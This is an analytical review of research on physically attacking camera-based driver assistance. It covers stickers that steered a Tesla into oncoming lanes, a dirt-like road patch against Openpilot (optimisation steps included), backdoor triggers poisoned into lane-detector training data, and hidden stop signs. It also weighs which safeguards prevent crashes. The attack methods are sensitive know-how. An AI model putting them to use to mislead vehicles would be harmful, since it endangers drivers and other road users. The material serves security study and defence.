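The team ran the search on five pictures and found a marking that created a false line in each. Two of the pictures showed the same outdoor area in different light, and others showed an underground garage and a dirty corner. Scores ranged from 108 to 579. The two highest scores came from clean ground with no other objects in view, and the lowest came from the dirty corner, where a marking had to be brighter to have an effect.

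The score measures how much a picture changes, which is not quite the same as whether a driver would notice. Jing and colleagues describe the markings as nearly invisible but did not test this on drivers. Because they could not control brightness precisely on a real road, they used white stickers, which stand out more than the faint markings the search had found in the digital pictures.

### The road tests

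In the first road test, Jing and colleagues drove towards the stickers from 15 metres away to 3 metres away and recorded 60 frames of the network's output. Even a single sticker could produce a false line. Turning the stickers at an angle to the road weakened the effect. Darkness did not weaken it, and in one arrangement made it stronger.

They also covered the car's three forward cameras in different combinations to see which ones affected lane detection. Only the main camera did, so the other two provided no check against a false line.

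In the second test, the team let the car cross an intersection in Autosteer at an average speed above 40 km/h. Before the crossing, the software correctly identified the line in the middle of the road as the left edge of the car's lane. It then mistook the stickers for a line, and the car swerved left to follow it. On the far side, the car was 5.1 metres off course, in the oncoming lane, and kept driving there. Nobody touched the controls. The paper describes one drive and does not say how many the team attempted.

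Jing and colleagues estimate that the car moved those 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds, less time than a driver needs to react to a surprise. That estimate is too short, because it matches a car travelling at a constant 40 km/h and already at 30° to the road from the start. A car that begins by driving straight would need a sideways acceleration of at least 12 m/s², about 1.2 times the force of gravity, and ordinary tyres cannot grip that hard. At 3 m/s², already a firm turn, the same shift takes about 1.8 seconds. An alert driver might therefore have time to respond, though with little to spare, and the car would cross the middle of the road before then.

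### How other lane detectors respond to a false line

Both demonstrations took place at intersections, with no painted lines to follow. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper, Sato and Chen (2022) object that lane-centring systems are generally not meant for intersections. This limits what the tests show about motorway driving. But the Tesla kept steering through the intersection, so its intended use did not protect it.

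Sato and Chen tested false lines on motorways in simulation, using recordings of real drives. A program searched for the most effective white line to draw on the road in each of 40 scenarios, with half meant to push the car left and half right. They counted an attack as successful if the car moved at least 73.5 cm in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds, far enough to touch the edge of its lane. The steering came from Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, combined with four research lane detectors of different types.

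| Lane detector | How it finds a line | Success of the drawn line | Strayed from the human driver's path without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | Adjusts preset straight lines | 90% | 20% |
| UltraFast | Picks one point in each row of the picture | 83% | 25% |
| SCNN | Judges every pixel | 58% | 30% |
| PolyLaneNet | Fits a curve | 30% | 5% |

Tesla's detector was of the same type as SCNN, and Openpilot's was of the same type as PolyLaneNet. Sato and Chen suggest that both companies deliberately chose the designs that resist drawn lines better. That is possible, but the table includes only one detector of each type, and Tesla trained its own network on different data.

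Training on worn lines may contribute to over-sensitivity, as suspected in Tesla's case, but the way a detector assembles a line evidently matters too. All four detectors were trained on the same road images, yet the drawn line succeeded three times as often against LaneATT as against PolyLaneNet. PolyLaneNet was the least accurate of the four on the standard lane detection test, so its resistance may partly reflect a weaker response to lines in general.

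### The separate steering hack

Keen Security Lab's report also describes a researcher steering the Tesla with a wireless gamepad, which news coverage often presented alongside the stickers. This was a conventional computer attack, carried out without deceiving the cameras. The researchers broke into the Autopilot computer remotely and inserted their own code into the program that sends steering commands to the rest of the car. They could then steer the car freely while it was parked or travelling at high speed with cruise control on. When the driver had just shifted from reverse to drive, they could steer it at speeds up to about 8 km/h.

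A manufacturer can prevent this kind of attack by repairing the software. Tesla said in a reply published by Tencent Keen Security Lab that it had fixed the main vulnerability in 2017 and released another security update in 2018, both before it received the lab's report. Neither update addressed the false lane. The stickers worked without any software tampering because the network was processing a genuine camera picture.

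The two attacks are connected because the researchers used their access to the car's computer to see the lane detector's output, which made it much easier to find effective markings. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) calls Jing and colleagues' method impractical because an attacker would have to take apart Tesla's software and run a new search for each location. This preparation takes a lot of work, but other drivers are still at risk once someone has done it, because their cars do not need to be hacked.

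### Tesla's answer

Tesla told the lab that the sticker attack was "not a real-world concern given that a driver can easily override Autopilot" with the steering wheel or brakes, and should always be ready to do so. It gave a similar answer about the wipers, noting that the researchers had placed a television directly in front of the windscreen and that drivers could switch the wipers to manual. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, publicly praised the research as "solid work".

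FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* reports that the findings did not qualify for a payment under Tesla's bug bounty program. In the article, Enrique Dans, a professor at IE Business School, compares the stickers to a booby trap and doubts that a manufacturer could guard against every deliberate change to a road. When Jing and colleagues later sent Tesla their results, the company confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour and repeated that drivers must pay full attention, but did not mention any plan to fix the problem.

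Tesla's answer is reasonable for the wipers, because wipers running on dry glass are a distraction that the driver can turn off. Tesla is also right that a Level 2 system leaves the driver responsible during the lane attack, but this doesn't show that drivers would prevent a crash. That depends on whether they are watching and how quickly the car swerves. A driver who has crossed the same intersection many times without trouble has little reason to expect a sudden turn towards oncoming traffic, and may have about a second to notice it and pull the wheel back.

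Tesla's later figures suggest that drivers' attention sometimes lapses. *Article 39*, a safety submission for European approval of its current system, covers 513 million lane changes in North America. The car had issued a driver-monitoring warning in the seven seconds before 2.5% of them. Tesla presents this as evidence of high attentiveness, and that may be true of most journeys. But stickers stay in place and affect every vulnerable car that passes, so an attacker needs only one of the drivers to be looking away.

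A booby trap such as a hole dug in a road endangers every driver, so people will soon report it. But a few stickers that no person would take for a lane line may stay there for a long time, because they don't affect most drivers. Even without an attacker, a detector that accepts a few stickers as a lane line might accept old paint or a repaired crack, although neither study tested this.

### Whether later versions have the same weakness

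No published study appears to have repeated the sticker test on a later version of Autopilot or on Full Self-Driving (FSD), the more capable system that Tesla now sells. The 2021 paper came out two years after the first report but used the same 2018 software.

The closest test on another Tesla used light instead of stickers. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, reports that projected images could make a Model X with hardware 2.5 steer into the oncoming lane. Security Affairs describes the car crossing the yellow line to follow projected lanes. Jing and colleagues note that this attack works only in the dark and that a driver can easily see it. Nassi and colleagues later tested hardware 3, but with projected people and road signs shown on digital billboards, not lane lines.

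FSD has since changed too much for the 2018 result to apply directly. Tesla says the system's core is a neural network that uses eight cameras and learns to drive by imitating people. A marking designed to exploit the old lane grid and steering rules might have no effect on it, but Tesla's description doesn't rule out a similar weakness. FSD is still a Level 2 system that relies on the driver to catch its mistakes.

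Other tests of FSD have looked at failures that did not involve false lane markings. In 2025 a Tesla owner drove two cars towards a wall painted to look like the road ahead. InsideEVs reports that a Model Y with hardware 3 and FSD version 12.5.4.2 did not detect the wall, and the driver had to brake every time. A Cybertruck with newer hardware and version 13 passed, according to the fan site Tesla Oracle (*Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails*, 2025). The test was informal, and the vehicle, hardware and software all differed, so it cannot show which change helped. In September 2026, a Belgian road-safety group found that FSD exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones the group tested around Brussels and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal (Sinkewicz, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*, 2026).

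The newer paper *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* describes a false-lane attack on other systems, in which sunlight shining through gaps in a canopy casts bright stripes on the road. The stripes misled three recent lane detectors. In simulations with Openpilot, the car went back to following the real lines or the kerb when there was only one false line, but a complete false lane made it leave its course in up to 100% of tests in two of the three scenarios.

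The researchers also tested the attack on a 2022 Honda Civic steered by a Comma 3X, a device that runs Openpilot. In a closed area, the car followed the stripes out of its lane and hit cardboard barriers. The real lane markings were only 1.6 metres apart, narrower than the car, so the software had an unusually poor alternative to the false lane. The paper describes a single drive. In its tests of defences, tracking lines over time instead of judging each frame separately blocked between 58.5% and 68% of the false lanes.

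## A road patch that steers a car out of its lane

The stickers that misled the Tesla lay at intersections, where no painted lines conflicted with them. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tried the harder task of steering a car out of a lane whose lines its camera can see clearly. Their attack, the Dirty Road Patch, is a grey rectangle that looks like repaired asphalt, with an adversarial pattern that looks like dirt. Where the patch covers a lane line, an identical line is drawn over the patch, and every part of the pattern must be darker than that line, so a driver still sees the correct lane.

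Sato and colleagues targeted Openpilot, mainly a version from December 2019. The attack is white-box and also requires a few of the car's dimensions and a recording of one ordinary drive along the road. They assumed the victim drives at the speed limit with at least five seconds of clear road ahead.

### Why one fooled frame is not enough

Openpilot's lane detector processes one frame every 50 milliseconds. Between frames the software sends five steering commands, each of which can turn the steering wheel by at most 0.25°. Manufacturers set such limits because the steering mechanism has a maximum speed and sudden movements make a car unstable. Even if the attack fooled the detector in one frame and the controller then set a target of 90°, the wheel would turn by only 5 × 0.25° = 1.25° before the next frame arrived.

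A simple model shows how little this moves the car. Assume that the speed v is constant, the tyres do not slip and all angles are small. Assume also that the front wheels turn 1° for every 15° of the steering wheel, a plausible ratio for a passenger car. The wheelbase L, the distance between the axles, is 2.65 metres, the value that Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, give for a 2017 Toyota RAV4, the model that recorded the test drives. If δ is the angle of the front wheels, ψ the car's heading relative to the lane and y its sideways position, then

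dψ/dt = vδ/L and dy/dt = vψ.

At 45 mph, v is 20.1 metres per second. Turning the steering wheel by 1.25° turns the front wheels by 0.083°, or 0.00145 radians. If they held that angle for the whole 50 milliseconds, the car would move sideways by

y = v²δt² / 2L = 20.1² × 0.00145 × 0.05² / (2 × 2.65) ≈ 0.00028 metres.

This is just under Sato and colleagues' limit of 0.3 millimetres. In practice the angle builds up during the frame, which cuts the movement to a third, about 0.09 millimetres. The car's heading has also changed slightly, so if the steering returned to straight over the next frame, the car would drift by about a centimetre a second, which the controller could easily correct.

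Now suppose that every frame fools the detector and the steering wheel keeps turning at its maximum rate of 25° a second. The angle of the front wheels is then δ = rt, where r is 25/15 = 1.67° a second, or 0.0291 radians a second. The steering angle grows in proportion to time, the heading to the square of time, and the sideways position to its cube:

y = v²rt³ / 6L.

At 45 mph this gives:

| Fooled frames in a row | Time | Sideways movement |
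|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 0.09 mm |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 1.2 cm |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 9 cm |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 31 cm |
| 20 | 1 s | 74 cm |

Fooling the system for twenty consecutive frames moves the car 8,000 times as far as fooling it for one. An attack that works in a random half of the frames would move the car far less than half as far as one that works in every frame, because the controller would steer back using the frames the system interprets correctly.

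The goal was to make the car reach the edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds, as in the later motorway tests with drawn lines. A car centred in its lane has a gap on each side equal to half the difference between the lane's width and the car's. A RAV4 is about 2.13 metres wide with its mirrors, so the gap is (3.6 − 2.13) / 2 = 0.735 metres on a standard American highway and (2.7 − 2.13) / 2 = 0.285 metres on a narrow local road.

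### Computing a patch for a moving car

Once the patch starts to work, the car turns, and the following frames show the road from positions that the recorded drive never passed through. A patch computed on the recording alone would therefore fit the wrong pictures. Expectation over transformation would average over many random positions, most of which the car never reaches. Sato and colleagues instead predicted where the car would go:

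1. The program converts the recorded frames into a view from above and pastes the current patch onto the same spot on the road in each of them.
2. It converts the first frame back into the driver's view and runs Openpilot on it, which produces a steering command.
3. A motion model like the one above calculates the car's position and heading at the next frame.
4. The program shifts and rotates the next frame to match, converts it back and runs Openpilot again. It continues in this way to the end of the clip. Shifting a picture leaves gaps at its edges, but the lane detector uses only the central part.
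5. The program calculates how each frame's result depends on the patch and averages these gradients, giving more weight to frames in which the patch fills more of the picture. It then adjusts the patch and removes any colour or excess brightness.
6. It repeats the whole process with the new patch until the predicted car moves far enough.

The attacker would ideally maximise the steering angle, but Openpilot's controller finds that angle by solving an optimisation problem, and there is no practical way to pass a gradient through it. Sato and colleagues therefore targeted the path that the controller tries to follow, which is computed one step earlier. The lane detector outputs points along the left and right lines. A standard least-squares fit turns each set of points into a smooth curve, and the average of the two curves is the path. The fit and the average both have exact formulas, so the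 gradient can pass through them to the network and on to the picture.

Write ρₜ(d) for the sideways position of the path at distance d ahead of the car in frame t, and ρₜ′(d) for its slope there. In essence, the attack is to

maximise Σₜ Σ_d s · ρₜ′(d) − λ‖Δ‖.

Here s is +1 to push the car left and −1 to push it right, Δ is the dirt pattern, and a larger λ makes the pattern fainter. The sum of the slopes along the path is roughly the sideways distance between its two ends. The sum is close to zero for a straight lane and large for one that appears to bend.

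The program also added random errors to the predicted positions and blurred the patch, so that the patch would still work if the car moved a little differently or the camera was slightly out of focus.

### Results on recorded drives

Sato and colleagues chose 40 ten-second clips from recordings of real drives in California, half on highways and half on local roads. For each clip, they computed one patch to steer the car left and another to steer it right, for 80 scenarios in total. The patches were digital in this test, and the motion model simulated the car's movement.

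| Dirt pattern | Success rate | Average time to reach the lane edge |
|---|---|---|
| Faintest | 97.5% | 0.903 s |
| Medium | 100% | 0.887 s |
| Most visible | 100% | 0.886 s |

These times are close to the shortest possible. If the steering wheel turns at its maximum rate throughout, the formula above gives 0.73 seconds on a local road at 45 mph and 0.78 seconds on a highway at 65 mph. The patches must therefore have bent the detected lane almost immediately and kept it bent.

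At highway speed, a real car would probably take longer to reach the line than the formula predicts. The car's calculated sideways acceleration exceeds 7 m/s² by the time it gets there, and tyres slip noticeably in so sharp a turn. Neither the formula nor the motion model that Sato and colleagues used accounts for this slip.

The researchers also compared the patch with two simpler attacks covering the same area. One used expectation over transformation on a single frame, and the other painted a straight white line across the lane. They tried many versions of each attack and kept the best.

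| Attack | Area 12 m long | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty Road Patch | 66% | 83% | 91% | 100% |
| Single frame, random views | 0% | 9% | 21% | 50% |
| Painted line | 3% | 14% | 31% | 54% |

The single-frame attack uses one frame instead of many and random positions instead of predicted ones, so comparing it with the patch does not separate the effects of these two differences. The painted-line result helps interpret the Tesla tests, whose stickers covered less than five metres of road. Against Openpilot on a marked road, even a 12-metre line almost never worked, which suggests that the missing lane lines at the Tesla test intersections mattered a great deal.

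In *Highway Hijackers*, Blazevic, Toch and Basic found a similar gap between single frames and a moving scene. They computed patches on one frame and tested them in a simulator against four other lane networks. When they pasted the patch into the same place in every camera image, it succeeded in 95% to 100% of scenarios. When they put it on the simulated road, so that it moved through the image as the car approached, it succeeded in 21% to 98%, depending on the network. Many of these successes were not swerves, because the test car braked whenever it lost the lane lines. For two of the networks, every success on the simulated road ended with the car at a standstill.

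The Dirty Road Patch succeeded at least 88% of the time when the car approached from 27 different starting positions, including some almost at the edge of the lane. It transferred less well between versions of Openpilot, where patches computed on one version worked on two others 63% of the time on average. Sato and colleagues could not test other manufacturers' systems because Openpilot was the only production system with public code.

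### Whether a driver would step in

The limit of 2.5 seconds comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to notice and recognise a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. The figure is for braking, but Sato and colleagues argue that it also suits steering, because a driver whose car steers itself is as passive about steering as an ordinary driver is about braking. They consider it a generous estimate of how quickly drivers react, and cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers could not prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Autopilot failed.

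The comparison with braking is questionable. A driver whose hands are resting on the wheel may feel it turn and grip it in much less than 2.5 seconds, though the team did not test this. But even a quick driver has little time, because the car reaches the line about a second after the steering goes wrong. In a follow-up workshop paper, Sato and colleagues considered a driver already alerted by the odd-looking patch. Alertness shortens the time needed to recognise the problem but not the time needed to move. If moving takes 0.75 seconds, the driver has only about 0.25 seconds to recognise the problem.

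A driver who reacts slightly too late to keep the car from touching a lane line might still prevent a crash. But the car's distance off course grows with the cube of time, so even a short extra delay matters. At 45 mph, a car that keeps steering the same way is 0.74 metres off course after one second and 2.5 metres off after a second and a half.

A driver could also take over before reaching the patch. To find out how many would, Sato and colleagues surveyed 100 people with driving experience, 79 of whom had used automated lane centring. Participants looked at pictures of a local road from the driver's seat, showing moments between 3 seconds and 1 second before the attack would succeed. For each picture, they said whether they would take control. The researchers told them the survey was about road surfaces and did not mention attacks.

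Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% would have taken over by the last picture, just before the steering began to change. At 2.5 seconds, when an average driver could still have reacted in time, fewer than 20% would have done so. With the two fainter patterns, the figure was below 15%, about the same as for a patch without dirt.

The participants looked at still pictures of one road, so their answers measure suspicion rather than how they would behave at the wheel. The researchers had also excluded anyone who would have taken over from the system on the road without a patch. The remaining participants trusted the system, which suits a study of likely victims, but they may not represent drivers in general.

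### From a paper road to a real car

Nobody has driven a car over a full-size printed patch. Sato and colleagues had no private test track and could not lawfully or safely put a patch on a public road, so they separately tested the steps that lead from the patch to a collision.

For the first test, the researchers built a one-twelfth-scale road out of printed paper, laid a printed patch on it and pointed Openpilot's own camera device at it. The software output a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° predicted in the digital version of the test. Without the patch, it output 0.9° to the right. With the patch, the angle stayed between 20° and 25° under 12 levels of light, and between 23° and 26° from 45 camera positions. The brightest light was 1,210 lux, equivalent to midday under cloud. The test did not include direct sun, which is roughly a hundred times brighter.

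The paper-road test showed that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed. But the camera stood still for each measurement, so the test did not establish that a printed patch would work across 15 or 20 consecutive frames from a moving car.

The second test, in a driving simulator that models tyre grip, was closed-loop: the software's decisions moved the car and so changed what the camera saw next. The car drove at 65 mph on a highway with a concrete barrier to the left of the lane, and at 45 mph on a local road with a truck approaching in the opposite lane. Every run with the patch ended in a collision, after an average of 0.97 seconds on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road. Without the patch, the car strayed by less than two centimetres on average. The paper describes ten runs from each of 18 starting positions but lists only 100 runs per road. The simulated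 patch was 70 metres long, almost twice as long as the longest one in the earlier tests, and no simulated driver or emergency brake intervened.

The third test used a real 2019 Toyota Camry with Openpilot installed, on a quiet dead-end road. Sato and colleagues replaced the lane detector's output with a sequence of false lane lines recorded in the simulator, rather than putting a patch on the road. The car drove at about 28 mph towards cardboard boxes just outside its lane. It hit the boxes in all ten trials, five times with its front and five times with its side. In ten trials without the false lines, it never touched them.

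Replaying a recording guarantees that the lane detector "fails" in every frame, so these ten collisions don't show how often a patch would fool it. The false lines also did not change when the real car moved differently from the simulated one, as they would have with a real patch in the camera's view. The trials do test the rest of the car. The controller followed the false lines, the steering carried out the controller's commands, and the lane departure warning stayed silent because it relied on the same lane detector.

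The Camry's own collision warning sounded in five of the ten trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency brake never operated. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota had set the brake to act only when a crash was almost certain, to avoid braking unnecessarily. The boxes may also have been a poor target, because cardboard reflects little radar and, as the workshop paper acknowledges, they were smaller than the objects used in established tests. The result is therefore weak evidence that the brake would also have failed to operate for a truck.

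### Why an accurate lane detector can steer badly

All these results are for Openpilot. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) tried the patch on the four research detectors they also attacked with a painted line. They measured each detector's accuracy on individual images, as developers of lane detectors usually do, and then let it steer a simulated car. The last column of the table shows how often a white-box patch pushed the car to the chosen edge of its lane within 2.5 seconds.

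| Lane detector | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, painted line | Accuracy, patch | Patch pushed the car to the lane edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| SCNN | 89% | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 58% | 36% | 75% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 68% | 53% | 48% |

LaneATT was the most accurate of the four detectors on ordinary pictures and on pictures with a painted line, but when it steered the car, it was the easiest to mislead with a painted line. PolyLaneNet, the least accurate on ordinary pictures, was the hardest to mislead with either attack.

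The usual accuracy score is the share of points on a lane line that the detector places within 20 pixels of the correct position. Several features of this score make it a poor guide to steering:

- A detected lane that lies 25 pixels to one side but runs parallel to the real one scores zero, although a car following it would still drive straight. A lane that bends gradually can keep most of its points within 20 pixels and still turn the car.
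- Points far ahead count as much as points just in front of the car, which matter more for steering.
- The score normally includes the lines of neighbouring lanes. Sato and Chen removed these from their own test.
- It treats each frame separately, so it ignores whether the errors in successive frames push the car the same way.

In one attacked image, SCNN scored 79% even though the lane lines it predicted curved strongly to one side, while PolyLaneNet scored 76% with lines almost parallel to the real ones.

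Some of the reversal may also come from the choice of test pictures. Those in the accuracy test came from the same collection as the detectors' training data, and were brighter and had more contrast than those in the driving test. Sato and Chen suspect that LaneATT had adapted too closely to that collection. In their 2022 paper, they found a correlation of −0.55 or lower between the usual scores and a measure taken from simulated driving. They conclude that work aimed only at raising the usual scores may have made steering worse. They propose a score based on the simulated steering error that a single frame would cause. Its correlation with the driving measure was 0.38 or higher, which is better but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

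PolyLaneNet is also less resistant than the table suggests. When any departure from the lane counted as a success, painted lines designed for PolyLaneNet itself worked 48% of the time, but lines designed for LaneATT worked on PolyLaneNet 90% of the time. The search for lines to fool PolyLaneNet had evidently missed effective ones. A low success rate can therefore result from a poor search as well as from a detector that is hard to fool. This weakens the suggestion that Openpilot's designers chose a type of detector that resists painted lines.

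The patch was much less effective without access to the detectors' weights. When Sato and Chen had to estimate gradients from the detectors' outputs, using the method that labsix used on Google's service, the patch succeeded only 25% to 53% of the time. The painted line did better on all four detectors. Requiring the patch to look like dirt may leave too little room for a search guided by such rough estimates.

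### Triggers hidden in the training data

An attacker who can tamper with a lane detector's training can cause errors without a computed pattern on the road. In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes some of the training data so that the finished model works normally until a chosen object, the trigger, appears in the picture. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, added a small patch of mud or a traffic cone to 10% of the training pictures and changed the lane labels in those pictures to match the error they wanted. They used an image generator to make the triggers blend into the scene.

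The detectors learned the false rule but still did their ordinary task almost as well. On city streets, LaneATT's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 74.2%, a drop a developer would hardly notice. When mud was digitally added to test pictures from the same collection, the attack's average success rate ranged from 66% to 76% across four detectors. Retraining LaneATT on clean pictures lowered one version's success rate only from 74% to 64%.

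Liao and colleagues tested the attack physically by placing real cones on four closed roads and taking 100 photographs by day and night. The attack was meant to shift every lane line sideways by 60 pixels, and its success rate was 57%. They define this as the share of lane points that landed within 20 pixels of the false position, not the share of photographs in which the whole lane moved. The rate is calculated per frame, with the same 20-pixel limit as the usual accuracy score. No car steered by the results, so the test does not show how far a cone would shift a moving car's path.

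## Whether a perception error becomes a crash

An error in a camera model's output leads to a crash only if it lasts long enough to affect the car's speed or steering and neither the car's safety systems nor the driver corrects it in time.

### Following one error through the car

Suppose a car travelling at 50 mph is catching up with another doing 30 mph, and a patch on the back of the slower car stops the detector from reporting it.

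The tracker may compensate for the detector's misses at first, because it predicts where each object will be next and deletes an object only after the detector has missed it several times in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists limits of six frames for Apollo and five for Autoware, both open-source driving systems, and 40 for a research tracker. If the patch hid the car in a random 60% of frames, the chance of the detector missing it in any given six frames in a row would be about 5%, and in any given 40 it would be less than one in 700 million. Real misses come in clusters, so both chances are higher in practice.

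Once the tracker deletes the slower car, the planning software does not brake for it, and the car behind holds its set speed. Many systems limit the commands that the planner can send. Openpilot, for example, allows at most 2 m/s² of acceleration and 3.5 m/s² of braking. Steering limits slow down a false swerve, as they did with the road patch, but command limits do not stop a car from holding a steady 50 mph.

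Automatic emergency braking calculates its own time to collision, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the closing speed, and brakes when that time gets too short. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) simulated a version whose thresholds depend on the car's own speed v, in metres per second. It brakes at 90% of full force when the time to collision falls below v/3.8 seconds, at 95% below v/5.8 and at full force below v/9.8. At 50 mph these thresholds are 5.9, 3.9 and 2.3 seconds.

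In the example the gap closes at 8.9 metres per second. When 19 metres remain, the time to collision is 2.1 seconds, so the system brakes at full force. But some cars get the distance from the same camera model that the patch attacks. If the patch makes the slower car look 38 metres farther away than it is, the calculated time is 6.4 seconds and the system does nothing.

A forward collision warning relies on the same distance, so a false value can delay the warning or prevent it. Warnings also fail without an attacker. US regulators are investigating crashes in which Tesla's self-driving feature did not alert drivers in fog, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026).

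The driver is the remaining safeguard. The gap to the other car shrinks by 22 metres during the 2.5-second reaction time used in the road patch study, so a driver who notices the problem at 19 metres will hit the other car before braking.

### Hiding a stop sign for long enough

Wang, Luo and colleagues measured how much protection tracking gives. They printed stop signs carrying published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and filmed them from a driver's path at distances from 45 to 4 metres. For each stretch of the approach, they recorded how often four detectors missed the sign. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph and deleted the sign from the detector's output at those rates. The tracker, planner and controllers ran as usual.

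No attack made the car run the stop sign in ten runs at each speed, although the strongest attack hid the sign in 71% of frames, averaged over all distances. The attacks worked best when the car was far from the sign and did not yet need to brake. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres from the sign, one of the attacks hid it in only 10% of frames. The tracker therefore registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

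The researchers then redesigned the attacks around the car. They optimised each patch only for distances between the point where the detector would normally first see the sign and the last point where the car could still stop. They also changed how often the optimisation used each apparent size. A sign of width L at distance D is s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A car at constant speed spends equal time on every metre of road, so the number of frames in which the sign has size s is proportional to

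|dD/ds| = fL/s².

Most frames therefore show a small sign, whereas earlier attacks had treated all sizes as equally common.

After both changes, the car ran the stop sign in 10% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector and speed, averaging about 70%. One redesigned attack hid the sign in 62% of frames, fewer than the strongest original attack, but caused a violation in 80% of runs at 30 mph and in every run at 35 mph. An attack that hides the sign in more frames on average can therefore cause fewer violations.

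Attacks sometimes defeated tracking without being redesigned. In the same simulator, a published T-shirt pattern made the car hit a pedestrian in 47% of runs, and a redesigned one did so in 82%. Wang, Luo and colleagues also deleted detections independently in each frame, which breaks up long streaks of misses and probably makes the tracker look more reliable than it is.

### How many crashes each intervention prevented

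Chen and colleagues tested Openpilot's later safeguards in a driving simulator. They wrote errors into the driving model's output rather than using actual patches. They took the sizes of these errors from earlier patch studies.

One error made the car ahead seem 10 metres farther away when it was within 80 metres, 15 metres farther within 25 metres and 38 metres farther within 20 metres. The other changed the curvature of the car's intended path by 3%, enough to change the steering angle by up to 10°. The car ahead cruised, sped up, slowed down or stopped suddenly, and in some scenarios another car changed lanes. Each combination of error and safeguards had 120 runs.

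Openpilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, ten of them when the car ahead stopped suddenly. With an attack and no safeguards, it crashed every time. When the attack falsified the distance to the car ahead, Openpilot followed that car until it was about 2 metres away, then stopped detecting it and accelerated. The table shows the share of runs in which the safeguards prevented an accident.

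| Safeguards switched on | False distance | False curvature | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Automatic braking, using the false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Automatic braking, using independent data | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command limits and automatic braking with independent data | 100% | 53% | 52% |
| Neural network that takes over the controls | 33% | 40% | 23% |

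Automatic braking prevented every accident caused by a false distance estimate when it had its own source of data, but only a fifth of them when it shared the camera model's error. The simulated independent source was never wrong, so the first result overstates how well braking would work with a real one. In the road patch study, the emergency brake on a real Camry never activated.

Steering errors were harder to stop. Automatic braking helped only when the vehicle ahead happened to trigger it and the car stopped before leaving its lane. A driver who reacted in one second instead of 2.5 did better and alone prevented 78% of accidents caused by false curvature. The neural network received clean data and prevented nearly all the forward collisions, but it often steered the car out of its lane.

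When both errors were present, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver with command limits and automatic braking prevented only about half. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the priority they gave automatic braking, which overrides the driver even when steering would work better. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the driver with command limits but no automatic braking prevented only 38%. The limits may have weakened the driver's emergency manoeuvres, though they did not test this.

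The simulated driver followed fixed rules and always reacted. The simulated attack also succeeded whenever its trigger condition held, so the percentages measure how well the safeguards worked, not the chance that a real patch would cause a crash.

### Driving programs that overruled their camera model

Planning rules can also stop an error before any emergency system has to act. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three agents (complete driving programs) from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition that uses the CARLA simulator, without changing the agents' code or settings. The attacker knew the camera model's weights but nothing about the rest of the agent.

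Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three driving agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails. A patch of random noise did not stop TCP, so the effect depended on the computed pattern. Patches designed to steer the car fooled the camera models of TCP and NEAT, but neither car left its lane.

Both models output waypoints, points the car should pass through next, and the agent calculates a steering direction from them. If that direction differs too much from the direction of the next GPS point on the planned route, the agent steers towards the GPS point instead. A PID controller then turns the direction into a steering command. The controller uses past errors as well as the current one, so a brief change in direction may have little effect.

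To find out which part had protected the cars, Wong and colleagues replaced the model's output with a constant left turn in both agents, and the cars still stayed in their lanes. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT still made its turn with the rules off, probably because of its controller. The researchers calculate that TCP's GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

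The GPS rule offers only narrow protection. It compares directions, so it cannot detect an unnecessary stop. Stopping is not always safe. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two deadly collisions involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla has kept the reasons they were stationary confidential. The rule also needs a planned route, and an attacker who knew the permitted deviation could try to stay within it. Wong and colleagues tested only two places on the map.

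A later CARLA study, *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), found much worse driving, with attacks lowering driving scores by up to 99%. The researchers edited the camera images, rather than using patches, to imitate three attacks: blur from sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and faint digital changes that make a detector register objects that aren't there. The two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, also had lidar, which the attacks did not alter.

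The driving score is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, hitting a pedestrian by 0.5 and running a red light by 0.7.

| Simulated attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
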